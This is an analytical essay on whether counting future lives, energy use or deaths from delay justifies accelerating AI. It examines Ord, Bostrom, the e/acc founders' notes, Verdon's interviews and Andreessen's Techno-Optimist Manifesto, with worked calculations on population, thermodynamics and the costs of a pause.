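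A delay also differs from a permanent slowdown. After a ten-year pause, civilisation stays ten years behind. If progress becomes 1 percent slower for good, the gap keeps widening, because what would have taken 1,000 years takes about 1,010, and what would have taken a million takes about 1,010,000. In Ord's terms, a slowdown stretches the curve of humanity's future instead of sliding it. If value rises in a straight line until a fixed end, a 1 percent slowdown loses 1 percent of the total. If value rises with the cube of time, as it might for a civilisation spreading outwards through space, the loss is nearly 3 percent. Neither percentage shrinks as the future gets longer, so people who favour caution cannot argue that a long future makes this loss negligible.

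To use this, an accelerationist has to show that a restriction on AI would slow progress permanently. Ord points out that people who claim to have sped history up face a matching difficulty, because if their improvement would have come anyway, they only brought it forward. He thinks this is probably true of farming, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. By the same reasoning, a law that holds AI back until a later government repeals it, or until another country builds the system, only postpones AI. Even a permanent slowdown does limited harm if progress has a ceiling. If progress would have reached that ceiling in 1,000 years, a 1 percent slowdown would delay it by about ten years.

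Delay might also make catastrophe more likely. A pause could let a careless developer take the lead, or leave humanity exposed for longer to dangers that AI could have removed. If a typical species lasts a million years, its chance of extinction is about one in 100,000 per decade. That is over a thousand times the break-even figure in the billion-year example, so any danger people face during a pause matters far more than the lost time. A pause that became a permanent ban could even count as an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, if it drastically curtailed humanity's potential. An accelerationist can therefore accept his whole calculation and still oppose a pause, but the objection would be based on the danger of pausing and hardly at all on the trillions of lives lost per second.

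### If progress brings the end closer

In the last row of the table, the end is no longer fixed. Ord examines that possibility in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If some invention will sooner or later destroy civilisation, or if growth exhausts resources that nothing can replace, advancing all progress by a year also brings the end a year sooner. People reach the better times earlier, but they lose a year at today's level and get nothing in exchange. Ord compares it to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving.

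Let v0 be the value of a year now and v1 the value of a year at the end. If the end date is fixed, advancing everything by one year gains about v1 − v0, because a final year replaces a present one. If the end also comes a year earlier, the advance loses about v0. Ord complains that economists and historians who praise progress rarely ask which case we are in. Models with an endless future obscure this question, because there are always more good years to bring forward. He adds that he isn't arguing against progress, only pointing out a gap in the usual case for it.

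The Substack post *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* offers accelerationists a reply, arguing that a world ended by its own progress probably had poor judgement and weak moral governance, and probably ended early, so it is likely to have held less value. The formulas give this some support. If q is the probability that the end date is fixed, v1 the value of the final year and v0 the value of the present one, the expected gain from a year's advance is q × v1 − v0. If the final year is a thousand times as valuable as the present one, any chance above one in a thousand that the end date is fixed makes the advance worthwhile.

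So uniform progress may well be good on balance, and delaying all of it bad. But the effect is at most about one year at the final level, which a slight change in the probability of extinction would outweigh. A pause on frontier AI would also hold back only one technology, while medicine, institutions and safety research carried on. Ord calls favouring some kinds of progress over others "differential progress", and its value depends on whether the part held back is more dangerous than the rest.

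### The people already alive

Bostrom also considers a utilitarian with a person-affecting view, who does not count it as a loss if trillions of possible future people are never born. If nobody alive in 2003 would live long enough to enjoy a settled galaxy, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people then living, or 240 billion years of life. Bostrom calls this a very large disaster, but one of the same general order as poverty, hunger and disease, so reducing existential risk would be very important without overriding everything else.

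He then asks what follows if some people now alive might survive to see it, because medicine learns to halt ageing in time. Given forecasters' poor record, he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below, say, 1 percent. Each survivor might have billions of years of experience, with greatly expanded mental powers. Beyond a certain point, more money seems to do little for a person's welfare (his example is Bill Gates), but he doubts that the same must hold for health and intelligence. If gains in those keep improving welfare, even a small chance of such a life has enormous expected value.

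On these assumptions speed matters a great deal, because people who die of old age before the technology arrives get none of its benefits. Bostrom says that when speed and safety conflict, someone who holds the total view should always choose safety, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh deaths from ageing against deaths in a catastrophe. So the case for hurrying is strongest on a view that rejects premise 1 of the population-counting argument, and the people it would save are already alive.

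About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the eight billion alive. If AI would give the same immense benefit to everyone alive when it arrived, a year's delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by up to three-quarters of a percentage point to be worthwhile for people alive today. On the total view, with a billion years ahead, a reduction of one part in a billion would be enough. Bostrom returned to the question of timing two decades later.

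## 2022: what the founding texts say should grow

Bostrom wanted as many good lives as possible, and energy mattered to him because it could support them. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, by Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon) and bayeslord, instead starts with energy and brings in living things because they use it. The two put the notes together quickly after a series of conversations, and what they say should grow changes several times over the course of the list.

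### From heat to markets

The list begins with the hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, from the physicist Jeremy England of MIT. He proposes that when an outside source such as sunlight keeps feeding energy into matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that are good at absorbing that energy and giving it off as heat, which might be how life started. Jezos and bayeslord take him to have shown that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless for work. The first quantity on the list is therefore energy use, though at this point they claim only that more of it is likely, not that more of it is good.

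The founders next introduce larger numbers of living things "as a byproduct". They say living things copy themselves because more entities burn more free energy. On this account, more bacteria would serve as well as more people. They then treat evolution as a special case of the same principle, and intelligence as a faster version of it that lets an organism find resources by spotting patterns. They suppose that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes a certain scale.

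Jezos and bayeslord then move from single organisms to "meta-organisms" such as states and companies, which compete for resources within a civilisation. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because it sends resources to whichever of these are useful to the whole. A utilitarian uses "utility" to mean welfare, but they use it to mean usefulness for getting resources, and in one line they write "utility/energy" as if the two were the same. On their account, capitalism increases the upkeep and growth of civilisation. They don't ask whether its members enjoy living in it. Their list moves from description to advice for the first time here, when they write that one goal of e/acc is to help this process of adaptation accelerate.

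Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on a theorem by the geneticist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population grows by 1 percent a year and the other half by 3 percent. The average is 2 percent, and as the faster half comes to make up more of the population, the average at first rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year. If the two halves grow by 0 and 4 percent instead, the average is still 2 percent but at first rises four times as fast. They conclude that regulators who suppress variance slow progress.

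But fitness in this theorem means the rate of reproduction, so Fisher's result describes how quickly the fastest breeders take over. It applies to antibiotic-resistant bacteria as much as to anything people would want more of. It also covers only inherited differences in an unchanging environment, so applying it to companies requires assuming that newcomers copy whatever made earlier companies succeed. The founders' other argument against regulators, that no central authority can gather enough information to steer a chaotic system, doesn't depend on Fisher's theorem and is more convincing without it.

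The founders then restate e/acc's goal in grander terms, as following the "will of the universe" by leaning into the thermodynamic bias towards "greater and smarter civilizations". These civilisations convert free energy into "utility", whereas at the start of the list matter converted it into entropy. Size and intelligence are now both goals, and energy is both the means of reaching them and the measure of success.

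The founders' last reason for growth is to preserve life. They say that most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and that intelligence will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach it, "in order to maintain the very special state of matter that is life". Here they seem to value life and intelligence for their own sake, which their thermodynamic argument gave them no reason to do. Verdon has since said that e/acc is neither left nor right but "up versus down". Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, traces "up wing" politics back to early transhumanism and connects it, through cybernetics, with a shift from centring the human to centring "Life itself". That is a fair description of where the notes end up, and it means that the future they favour might contain very few people.

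### Where future people appear

Verdon explained his thinking at much greater length in December 2023, in a nearly three-hour interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*). He cited future people as a reason for acceleration only once in the interview.

When Fridman raised the scale of the damage that AI might do, Verdon replied that people could use AI to augment themselves, harness far more energy and settle other planets, and that they would forgo all of this if they never built it. He then spoke of "responsibility to the future humans we could carry", because a bigger civilisation has a higher carrying capacity (in ecology, the population that an environment can support). For the sake of those humans, he said, "we have to make the greater grander future happen."

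This is a short version of the population-counting argument. But Verdon was arguing against a "hard cutoff", in which nobody ever builds the technology, and a permanent ban would prevent those lives. He didn't say that building AI ten years later would prevent them too, and he didn't estimate how many there would be. When Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground between a cutoff and "all systems go", Verdon answered that markets would supply the caution.

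Elsewhere in the conversation, people appear mostly as a means to progress. Verdon expects progress to be exponential because research attracts more people, resources and intelligence as it succeeds. Fridman read out four goals from a blog post called "What the F* is e/acc?", including increasing human flourishing through policies that favour population and economic growth. This could mean that population growth helps people flourish or that it is part of flourishing. Fridman asked Verdon to build on the list, but Verdon didn't say which reading he favoured. He described humans, technology, capital and memes as one coupled machine that should engineer its own growth.

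Verdon gives little weight to Bostrom's other reason to hurry, that people now alive might escape death from ageing. When Fridman asked if he would like to be immortal, Verdon said "I am for death". He argued that death makes room for youth and novelty, although he would like people to live longer so they have more time to learn. In his July 2026 interview with Manifold, he put more weight on saving and lengthening lives, but he still argued that if immortality were optimal, evolution would have produced it.

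In the 2026 interview, Verdon does count minds. He says that civilisation progresses as fast as it makes discoveries, which depends on how many highly intelligent minds are running in parallel, each with some chance of a stroke of genius. If each averages one important idea every thousand years, a million of them produce a thousand such ideas a year. He wants more minds because they would discover more, and doesn't add that existing would be good for them, which is what matters on the total view.

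### From likely to good

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon said the core thesis of e/acc is that thermodynamic adaptation got us here, "and that process is good and we should keep it going." Only the claim about how we got here could be physics. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume complained about writers who move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step, and Verdon's sentence is a clear example.

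One reader made the point in a comment beneath *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* by imagining a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines, because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should break down and nourish younger living things. The founders could answer that a living patient uses more free energy than a dead one, so thermodynamics favours treatment. But the tumour also copies itself and consumes energy, often faster than the tissue around it. Even if thermodynamics did favour treatment, her energy consumption isn't why the doctor should treat her.

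When Fridman said he was wary of reducing human civilisation to an equation, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, which people can refuse to believe in but have to obey. If that is right, thermodynamics doesn't need a movement to support it. No AI regulation could break a law of physics, and a slow-growing civilisation obeys thermodynamics as completely as a fast-growing one. Verdon also said that the law is statistical and that "we're not on stiff rails". That leaves room for choice, but then the comparison with gravity is no longer a guide to what people should do.

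Verdon gave a better reply in 2026, under the slogan "accelerate or die". He argued that whoever stops adapting will lose out to those who carry on, so people who want their genes, ideas or company to last should speed up. This avoids Hume's complaint because it starts from something people already want. But it gives people who want something else no reason to speed up. The physicist Steve Hsu, who hosts Manifold, described some such people, who don't care how much better than humans the successors are if humans are gone. Verdon said he understood the feeling, but that one has to step outside the game and look at all the competing tribes and ideas from above. Sidgwick would have agreed with him about impartiality, but impartiality is a moral demand and doesn't follow from any equation about heat.

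### What the physics predicts

There is also a question about whether the physics supports the prediction, leaving morality aside. Jezos and bayeslord derive dissipative adaptation from the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No single theorem has that name. It runs together the Jarzynski equality, the Crooks fluctuation theorem and the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which are related but distinct. The exponential in their claim comes from the kind of relation that Gavin Crooks studied. For a system in surroundings at temperature T, compare a path from state A to state B with the same path run backwards:

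P(A→B) / P(B→A) = e^(Q/kT)

Q is the heat released on the way from A to B, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If Q is ten times kT, the forward path is about 22,000 times as likely as the reverse, so a change that releases a lot of heat is very hard to undo.

The founders' claim, however, is about which of several futures will happen. To compare B with another possible outcome, C, write the equation for each and divide:

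P(A→B) / P(A→C) = e^((Q_B − Q_C)/kT) × P(B→A) / P(C→A)

The second factor on the right can outweigh the first. Suppose the path to B releases 20 kT of heat and the path to C 10 kT. The difference in heat favours B by a factor of 22,000. But if the return from B is a million times rarer than the return from C, then C is still about 45 times as likely as B. This happens when a barrier stands in the way, which is why petrol can be stored for years even though burning it would release a great deal of heat.

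The formula is even less informative at the scale of human affairs. A burning match gives off roughly 1,000 joules, more than 10^23 times kT at room temperature, so it will never unburn. But the equation doesn't predict whether anyone will strike the match, or whether a government will allow a data centre.

Verdon's scepticism about forecasting is hard to reconcile with his optimism. He refuses to give a probability that AI will kill everyone, because he thinks civilisation is too chaotic for such estimates, and says that the laws of physics are the only prior we have. Yet he also thinks those laws show that the future will be "better and grander statistically". He could reply that chaos rules out detailed forecasts but not broad ones. Nobody knows what the weather will be on a given day next July, but in London it will very probably be warmer than in January. That defence is reasonable in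 principle, but the weather forecast relies on experience of many past summers, and we have no comparable sample of civilisations to show whether those that use more energy do better.

Energy use alone also gives odd results, since a wildfire gives off heat much faster than the forest it destroys. The obvious answer is that the fire soon burns out. By 2026 Verdon's measure included time. He asked how much energy a life form uses to maintain its state and how long it lasts, and said he was trying to maximise the "coherence time of civilization". He thinks the things that last longest also capture the most free energy. Bacterial spores are a counterexample, because they survive for years by almost completely shutting down their metabolism.

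Verdon says he is preparing papers on the framework with researchers from the school of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. The papers will have to deal with two different meanings of "free energy". Friston's is a statistical quantity, roughly a ceiling on how surprising an organism finds its sensations, and on his theory organisms keep it low. E/acc wants civilisation to capture as much free energy as possible in the physical sense, which is measured in joules. Verdon believes that these two aims go together, but this needs an argument.

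If what matters is how long civilisation lasts, delay does no harm in itself. A ten-year pause doesn't make civilisation end ten years sooner, and a pause that prevented extinction might make it last far longer. Verdon therefore has to show that going slowly is dangerous. He tries to do this by imagining two Earths, one that keeps accelerating and one that sinks into a technological dark age under a world government. When an asteroid comes, only the accelerated Earth can defend itself. This is a good argument against a dark age lasting many thousands of years, but a weak one against a ten-year delay, because a natural extinction is extremely unlikely in so short a time.

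### Joules and welfare

Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that effective altruists and accelerationists are both trying to do good but disagree about what to measure. He says effective altruists count units of pleasure, or "hedons". He thinks this leads to silly answers, such as wireheading, in which people stimulate their brains directly and feel wonderful while they waste away, or worrying about pain on shrimp farms. He says energy is a better measure than hedons or GDP, because it is an objective quantity "that cannot be gamed", while the value of a currency changes.

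His measure is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much power they use. A Type I civilisation, as he defines it, uses as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and a Type II civilisation uses the sun's entire output. People now use about 20 terawatts, so Type I would require about 9,000 times as much power and Type II about 20 trillion times as much.

For the last two centuries, energy use has been a fairly good sign of how well people were doing. Since 1800 the world's population has grown about eightfold and its energy use about thirtyfold, while life expectancy has more than doubled. But the connection is loose even now. Costa Ricans live about as long as Americans while using less than a quarter as much energy per person. An LED bulb uses a small fraction of the power of a filament bulb to give the same light, so a city that switches to LEDs uses less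 energy and its people are no worse off.

Total energy is the number of people multiplied by the power each one uses, plus any power machines use for purposes other than serving people. Ranking futures by total energy can give the opposite order from ranking them by Sidgwick's total happiness, as in these four imaginary worlds.

| World | People | Power per person | Total power | Average welfare | Total welfare |
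|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and thrifty | 20 billion | 1 kW | 20 TW | 50 | 1,000 billion |
| Much like ours | 10 billion | 2.4 kW | 24 TW | 50 | 500 billion |
| Small and lavish | 1 billion | 48 kW | 48 TW | 60 | 60 billion |
| Unconscious machines only | 0 | none | 1,000 TW | none | 0 |

The last world is the best and the first is the worst when judged by energy, but the ranking is reversed on the total view. Someone who counted future lives and someone who counted joules would therefore agree about AI only if it increased both.

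Verdon speaks of energy that goes towards the sustenance and growth of civilisation, so a defender might say that wasted energy shouldn't count. Someone would then have to decide what counts as sustenance and what counts as waste, and a physicist could no longer read the measure off an instrument.

Verdon's engineering work also points away from energy. His company, Extropic, is trying to build chips that use far less power, and he told Manifold that it was hard to beat a 10,000-fold gain in intelligence per watt. He explained that civilisation's total intelligence is its wattage multiplied by its intelligence per watt, and he considers this total "the ultimate good". By that formula, a 10,000-fold gain at today's 20 terawatts would do slightly more good than reaching Type I on the Kardashev scale with today's chips, even though it would not move civilisation up the scale at all. So his ultimate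 aim is to increase intelligence. Because nobody has a unit for intelligence, he loses the objectivity that was his reason for preferring energy to pleasure.

In 2026 he also argued more strongly against hedonic utilitarianism. He said that pleasure and pain are only the body's noisy estimates of its chances of persisting, so it makes more sense to aim directly at persistence. When rationalists in Berkeley ask him why he is trying to maximise suffering, he answers, "What is suffering?", and says that it isn't an objective thing in physics.

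A woman who asks for pain relief in labour wants the pain to stop, and she isn't misjudging her chances of survival. Pain may well have evolved as a warning, but hers would be just as bad if it warned of nothing. Verdon seems to accept this when he isn't talking about theory, since he also told Manifold that people should avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future.

Wireheading is a serious objection to hedonism, and many utilitarians accept it. They hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, or in goods such as friendship and knowledge, and they can add up this welfare just as Sidgwick added up happiness. Verdon's complaint about slot machines and TikTok therefore doesn't refute the total view. His stronger claim is that suffering isn't objective at all. If he extended that claim to welfare in general, the total view would fail because there would be nothing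 to add up. "More good lives" would then give nobody a reason to hurry, so he couldn't make the extended claim and also rely on premise 1.

### Whether unconscious systems would lose

The last row of the table is a world with an enormous energy supply and nobody to enjoy it. Jezos and bayeslord anticipated this worry in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, where they say there is no need to fear "zombie" forms of higher intelligence, because these would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious ones. If they are right, growth in energy would at least bring conscious minds with it.

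They don't explain what disadvantage zombies would have. Earlier in the notes they suggest that consciousness arises automatically when intelligence is large enough. In that case highly intelligent zombies can't exist, so conscious minds would have none to outcompete. If zombies can exist, then consciousness is something extra, and a system that did the same work without it would be no worse at gathering energy and might take fewer resources to run.

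The founders' view gets some support from the fact that evolution produced conscious animals, which suggests that consciousness probably either helps a brain or is a by-product of something that does. But this is evidence only about brains. Plants and algae, which as far as anyone knows feel nothing, capture around 100 terawatts through photosynthesis, about five times what human civilisation uses, and conscious animals have not displaced them. Verdon's own example of an intelligence that does what people can't is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. Whether more capable AI systems would have welfare is a separate question, and the notes don't provide a way to answer it.

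### How far the argument is theirs

Verdon appealed once, in 2023, to the number of people a larger civilisation could support. It is fair to quote him on this, but the founders did not base their view on counting future people. In the 2022 notes, larger populations follow from energy use, and in 2026 Verdon rejected the pleasure and pain that a hedonistic utilitarian would add up. In Truthdig, Torres attributes the reasoning about unfathomable numbers of future people to the longtermists in effective altruism, where the developed version of the argument comes from.

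E/acc may not have a worked-out ethics. A writer at The Roots of Progress, who likes the movement's optimism, calls it a meme and not a philosophy because he can find little in it beyond "memes and vibes". Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both e/acc and effective altruism as a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses. The notes are certainly hasty, but Verdon was defending the same physical standard four years later, in front of a physicist and even though it made him less popular in Berkeley, so he probably believes it.

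Jezos's advice about money fits that standard better than it fits a concern for future lives. According to Mother Jones, he wrote that giving to charity is a waste because a charity "is not a self-sustaining/growing organism like a corporation", and he advised people to invest in startups. A charity that hands out mosquito nets may never grow, but the children it saves can grow up and have children of their own, so someone counting lives would count them first.

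## 2023: Andreessen's manifesto and the claim that delay kills

On 16 October 2023, Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the web browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted a long essay on the firm's website called *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). Unlike the founders of e/acc, he gives a population figure, writing that the Earth is "dramatically underpopulated" and could "quite easily" hold 50 billion people or more. He also writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which a suppressed AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

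These two claims are about different people. Most of the 50 billion don't exist yet and may never exist, while the supposed murder victims are people who would be alive to benefit if the AI came on time. Andreessen comes closer to the population-counting argument than Jezos and bayeslord do, but he doesn't make it, because he never combines the claims to estimate how many of the 50 billion a year's delay would prevent from living.

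Readers had good reason to treat the essay as an e/acc text. Andreessen says he believes in accelerationism, takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, and lists "patron saints" in place of footnotes. Jezos and bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical and their names start with an @ sign. But Andreessen doesn't share Land's view that mankind is only capitalism's host, and insists that "all the machines work for us".

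Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, called the essay an effective-accelerationist manifesto. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"* took Andreessen to mean that impeding AI in any way is murder, which is a fair reading of "any deceleration". The economist Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, endorsed the essay with a couple of reservations and welcomed it as a cure for the gloom of the 2010s. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with most of Andreessen's statements but not with his dismissal of existential risk from AI. Andreessen's firm still promotes the essay, and on 1 January 2026 it reposted a podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, answer questions about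 it.

### Fifty billion people

Andreessen gives no source for the figure of 50 billion. He also suggests that the world's population "may already be shrinking", which is wrong. The United Nations (2024) expects it to grow from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly by 2100. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092. Andreessen's figure is almost five times either peak.

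Andreessen may be right that the planet could hold far more people than it does, since he assumes abundant intelligence, energy and goods. But he also wants to raise everyone to the energy use "we" have and then multiply it by a thousand. If "we" are Americans, who use about 9 kilowatts each, 50 billion people at a thousand times that rate would use 450,000 terawatts, about two and a half times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat and make the planet uninhabitable, so at least the energy target could not be met until most people lived off Earth.

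The weaker step is Andreessen's claim that abundance "therefore ultimately means more people". For most of history it did, because more food allowed more children to survive, but people in rich countries now have small families. In *The End of Economic Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2022) gives fertility rates of 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. A population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. According to the United Nations, population had peaked in 63 countries and areas before 2024, and in most of them low fertility is the main reason for the decline.

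A lack of food isn't why Italians have small families. AI might help make housing and childcare cheaper, which might persuade some couples to have another child. But Andreessen's argument depends on families becoming much larger, and he gives no reason to expect that.

The population could also grow if people lived longer. Jones mentions that new discoveries might eventually reduce mortality to zero. Even then, a few years' delay to AI would not be the obstacle to reaching 50 billion people, because at about 130 million births a year, getting there would take more than 300 years, and longer if families everywhere became as small as those in Italy.

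### More minds, more ideas

Andreessen wants more people mainly because people have ideas. He takes this argument from the American economist Julian Simon, who called people "the ultimate resource" because they invent ways around shortages. Bradley (2023), in *"The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (Marc Andreessen in the energy debate)*, welcomes Andreessen as part of Simon's tradition.

The argument relies on a difference between ideas and ordinary goods. If one person eats a loaf of bread, nobody else can eat it, but any number of people can use the same recipe. Economists call ideas "nonrival" for this reason. A larger population needs more bread, but it can use the same recipes and has more people who might invent new ones.

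Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this into a model. Let A be the level of technology, p the population, and g the research productivity of each person. Then

growth rate of A = g × p.

Suppose a million people have enough good ideas to improve technology by 0.01 percent a year. Ten million equally inventive people would improve it by 0.1 percent a year, and all ten million could use every improvement.

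Kremer also assumes that for most of history technology limited how many people the land could support. Better technology would then lead to more people, who would in turn improve technology, so a larger population should also have grown faster. His figures broadly fit this. In the year 1 there were about 170 million people, increasing by 0.06 percent a year. By 1960 there were 3 billion, increasing by 2 percent. Growth then began to slow even though the population was larger than ever. Kremer can account for this by assuming that people have fewer children once they become rich.

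He also found something like a natural experiment. When the ice melted at the end of the last ice age, the rising sea separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and nearby Flinders Island. Larger regions would have started with more people. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and calendars, and then mainland Australia. Tasmanians had no boomerangs or spear-throwers and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If population made no difference, the chance of the five regions coming in this order would be 1 in 120.

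Five cases are not many, and the larger land masses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. Still, it would be odd if population had no effect. Collins points out in *More people, more ideas* that a hundred people will have more ideas than one, even with diminishing returns. But how much another 40 billion people would add depends on how quickly those returns diminish.

Jones allows for them with a more general equation. With N for population,

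growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β).

α sets the general rate at which people have ideas. If λ is below 1, some people duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows. Estimates of β are about 3 when λ is 1 and income per person rises in proportion to A. Each time A doubles, the same population then produces an eighth of the previous growth rate. To keep growth steady, the population therefore has to grow eightfold every time income per person doubles.

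By the same equation, a world that settled at 50 billion people would have about six times as many inventors as one that stayed at 8.2 billion. In the long run, income per person would be higher by a factor of the cube root of six, or about 80 percent. That gain is worth having, but it is modest for a sixfold increase in population. The estimate also leaves out anything that gets scarcer as population grows. Kremer warns that population growth could reduce income in the long run if natural resources run out or technology has a ceiling, and he says that his model "should not be taken as a call for increased population".

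Jones himself was more worried about a falling population. If income per person is growing at 1 percent a year when the population starts to fall by 1 percent a year, his main estimates imply that the flow of new ideas gradually stops. Income per person levels off at 60 to 90 percent above where it started, while the population shrinks towards zero. He calls this outcome the "Empty Planet" and presents it as a possibility, not a forecast.

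### What the extra people are for

All this concerns what extra people do for everyone else, whereas premise 1 is that extra good lives make the world better in themselves. A contented shepherd who never invents anything adds to the total on Sidgwick's view but contributes nothing in Kremer's model. An inventor who is miserable all her life may greatly benefit others in that model, though Sidgwick would count her own misery against creating her. Someone with a person-affecting view can accept the argument from ideas without accepting premise 1, so long as the ideas benefit people who will exist anyway.

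Jones separates the two kinds of value in his model. In its simplest version, the welfare of a generation is log c + ε log N, where c is consumption per person, N is population, and ε is the weight placed on the number of people as such. A larger population also raises c, because more people have more ideas. If knowledge per person stays the same, the total weight on log N is ε + γ, where γ measures how strongly ideas from a larger population raise income. In his baseline, γ is 0.375.

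Andreessen relies mostly on γ. He welcomes the extra billions because some of them will be scientists, artists and visionaries, and he expects the abundance they create to support still more people. He comes closest to ε when he says that the ultimate mission of technology is "to advance life", and when he lists depopulation among his enemies. He expects everyone's lives to improve, but he never says that being born into a good life is a benefit, or that having more such lives makes the world better in itself.

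If AI can produce ideas, γ shrinks. Suppose machines do as much research as M people, so that N + M replaces N in Jones's equation, and let λ be 1. With no machines, raising the population from 8 to 16 billion doubles the flow of ideas. If machines do as much research as a trillion people, the same increase adds less than 1 percent. Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and people the ultimate resource, but the better AI gets at solving problems, the less population matters for research. That leaves ε, and he doesn't defend it.

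A supporter could reply that machines will complement people rather than replace them. If an AI system could do everything in a laboratory except choose worthwhile questions, each person who could choose them would become more valuable. This may be true for some time, but it supports speeding up AI to increase the population only if the number of people continues to limit progress however good AI becomes.

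Jones's work suggests a better argument for AI. He notes that AI could help us produce enough new ideas for living standards to keep rising even as the population falls. This is a good reason to want AI eventually but little reason to hurry, because on his main estimates technology would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the level where it stagnates. Getting AI a few years later would therefore make little difference.

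### How many deaths a delay would cause

The claim about deaths doesn't depend on extra people. It starts from the 60 million or so who die each year, a round figure that The Washington Times (2023) also gives. A rough formula for the deaths caused by a year's delay is

D × c × r × t.

D is the number of deaths in a year, c is the share of them that only AI would prevent, r is the share of those people the treatment would reach, and t is the part of the year's delay that gets passed on to patients. If c, r and t are all 100 percent, the answer is 60 million. If c is 20 percent and the other two are 50 percent, it is 3 million. These lower percentages are guesses, but they show how quickly the total falls if AI can't prevent every death, the treatment doesn't reach everyone, or only part of the delay is passed on to patients.

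The Washington Times reports one attempt to estimate c. The automation writer Pascal Bornet calculated that intelligent automation could reduce early deaths by 10 to 30 percent, which the newspaper converted to 6 to 18 million lives a year. That result is too high because the newspaper applied a percentage of early deaths to all deaths, including those of people in their nineties. Averting a death also means postponing it, perhaps by 70 years for a two-year-old who survives an infection but by two for a ninety-year-old.

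Andreessen's own examples are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. Car crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 2 percent of D, and friendly fire kills very few. Sepsis, a reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure, is a more promising target. It kills 11 million people a year, according to World Health Organization figures in Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024), which also describes work at the University of California San Diego on detecting it early with AI. If earlier warnings prevented one in ten of these deaths, they would save 1.1 million people a year. But hospitals can use a sepsis alarm without a more powerful frontier model, so a pause in training such models wouldn't take the alarm away. Only treatments that depend on the delayed AI belong in c.

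r is low where the most preventable deaths occur. The United Nations reports that just under 5 million children died before the age of five in 2023, and that 95 percent of them lived in countries whose populations should still be growing at mid-century, such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Many of these children died of pneumonia, diarrhoea or malaria, which doctors already know how to treat. They needed a clinic more than a discovery. Who would receive AI's benefits is a dispute of its own, but a cure that a patient can't get won't save her, however early it comes.

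As for t, suppose AI would discover a cancer drug in 2030 and regulators would approve it in 2038. If a pause delays the discovery to 2031 and nothing else changes, approval moves to 2039 and patients lose the whole year. The victims are the people who die in the last year before the drug arrives. But patients lose only part of the year if researchers spend the pause building laboratories and recruiting patients for trials, or if developers catch up afterwards with faster chips.

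They can also lose more than a year if a temporary restriction becomes permanent. Andreessen's example is nuclear power. In 1973, President Nixon called for 1,000 American plants by 2000, but the country never built that many. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the rule that people should show a new technology is safe before using it, and calls the outcome perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime. Cost overruns and cheap gas also played a part, but he is right to worry that a delay can last much longer than anyone intended.

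### Whether delay is murder

Even if a pause led to several million deaths, it wouldn't follow that the people who imposed it were murderers. Murder ordinarily means killing someone unlawfully and on purpose. Most people think that failing to save a drowning swimmer when you could have swum out to her is bad, but not nearly as bad as killing her by holding her head under water.

A regulator who slows AI stops other people from attempting a rescue, which goes further than declining to attempt one. Someone who held back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowned would bear serious blame, so Andreessen's charge of murder is more plausible than it first looks. But the regulator's reason matters. Suppose a police officer stops an ambulance with untested brakes from driving through a crowded market to reach a patient. The patient may die as a result, but the officer isn't a murderer if he has good reason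 to think the ambulance would run people over. People who want to slow down AI believe they are in the officer's position. If they are wrong about the danger, they are making a terrible mistake, but they aren't committing murder.

Supporters of a pause don't intend the deaths, either. Many philosophers, in a tradition that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, distinguish between harm that people intend and harm that they only foresee. A pilot who bombs an arms factory may know that some of its neighbours will die, but his plan doesn't depend on their deaths, as it would if he bombed them to terrify the enemy. A pause doesn't depend on deaths from cancer to achieve its purpose, and its supporters would be delighted if every patient recovered. They still have to justify the deaths they foresee, as the pilot who bombs the factory does, by showing that what they hope to prevent is bad enough and that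 there is no less harmful way to prevent it.

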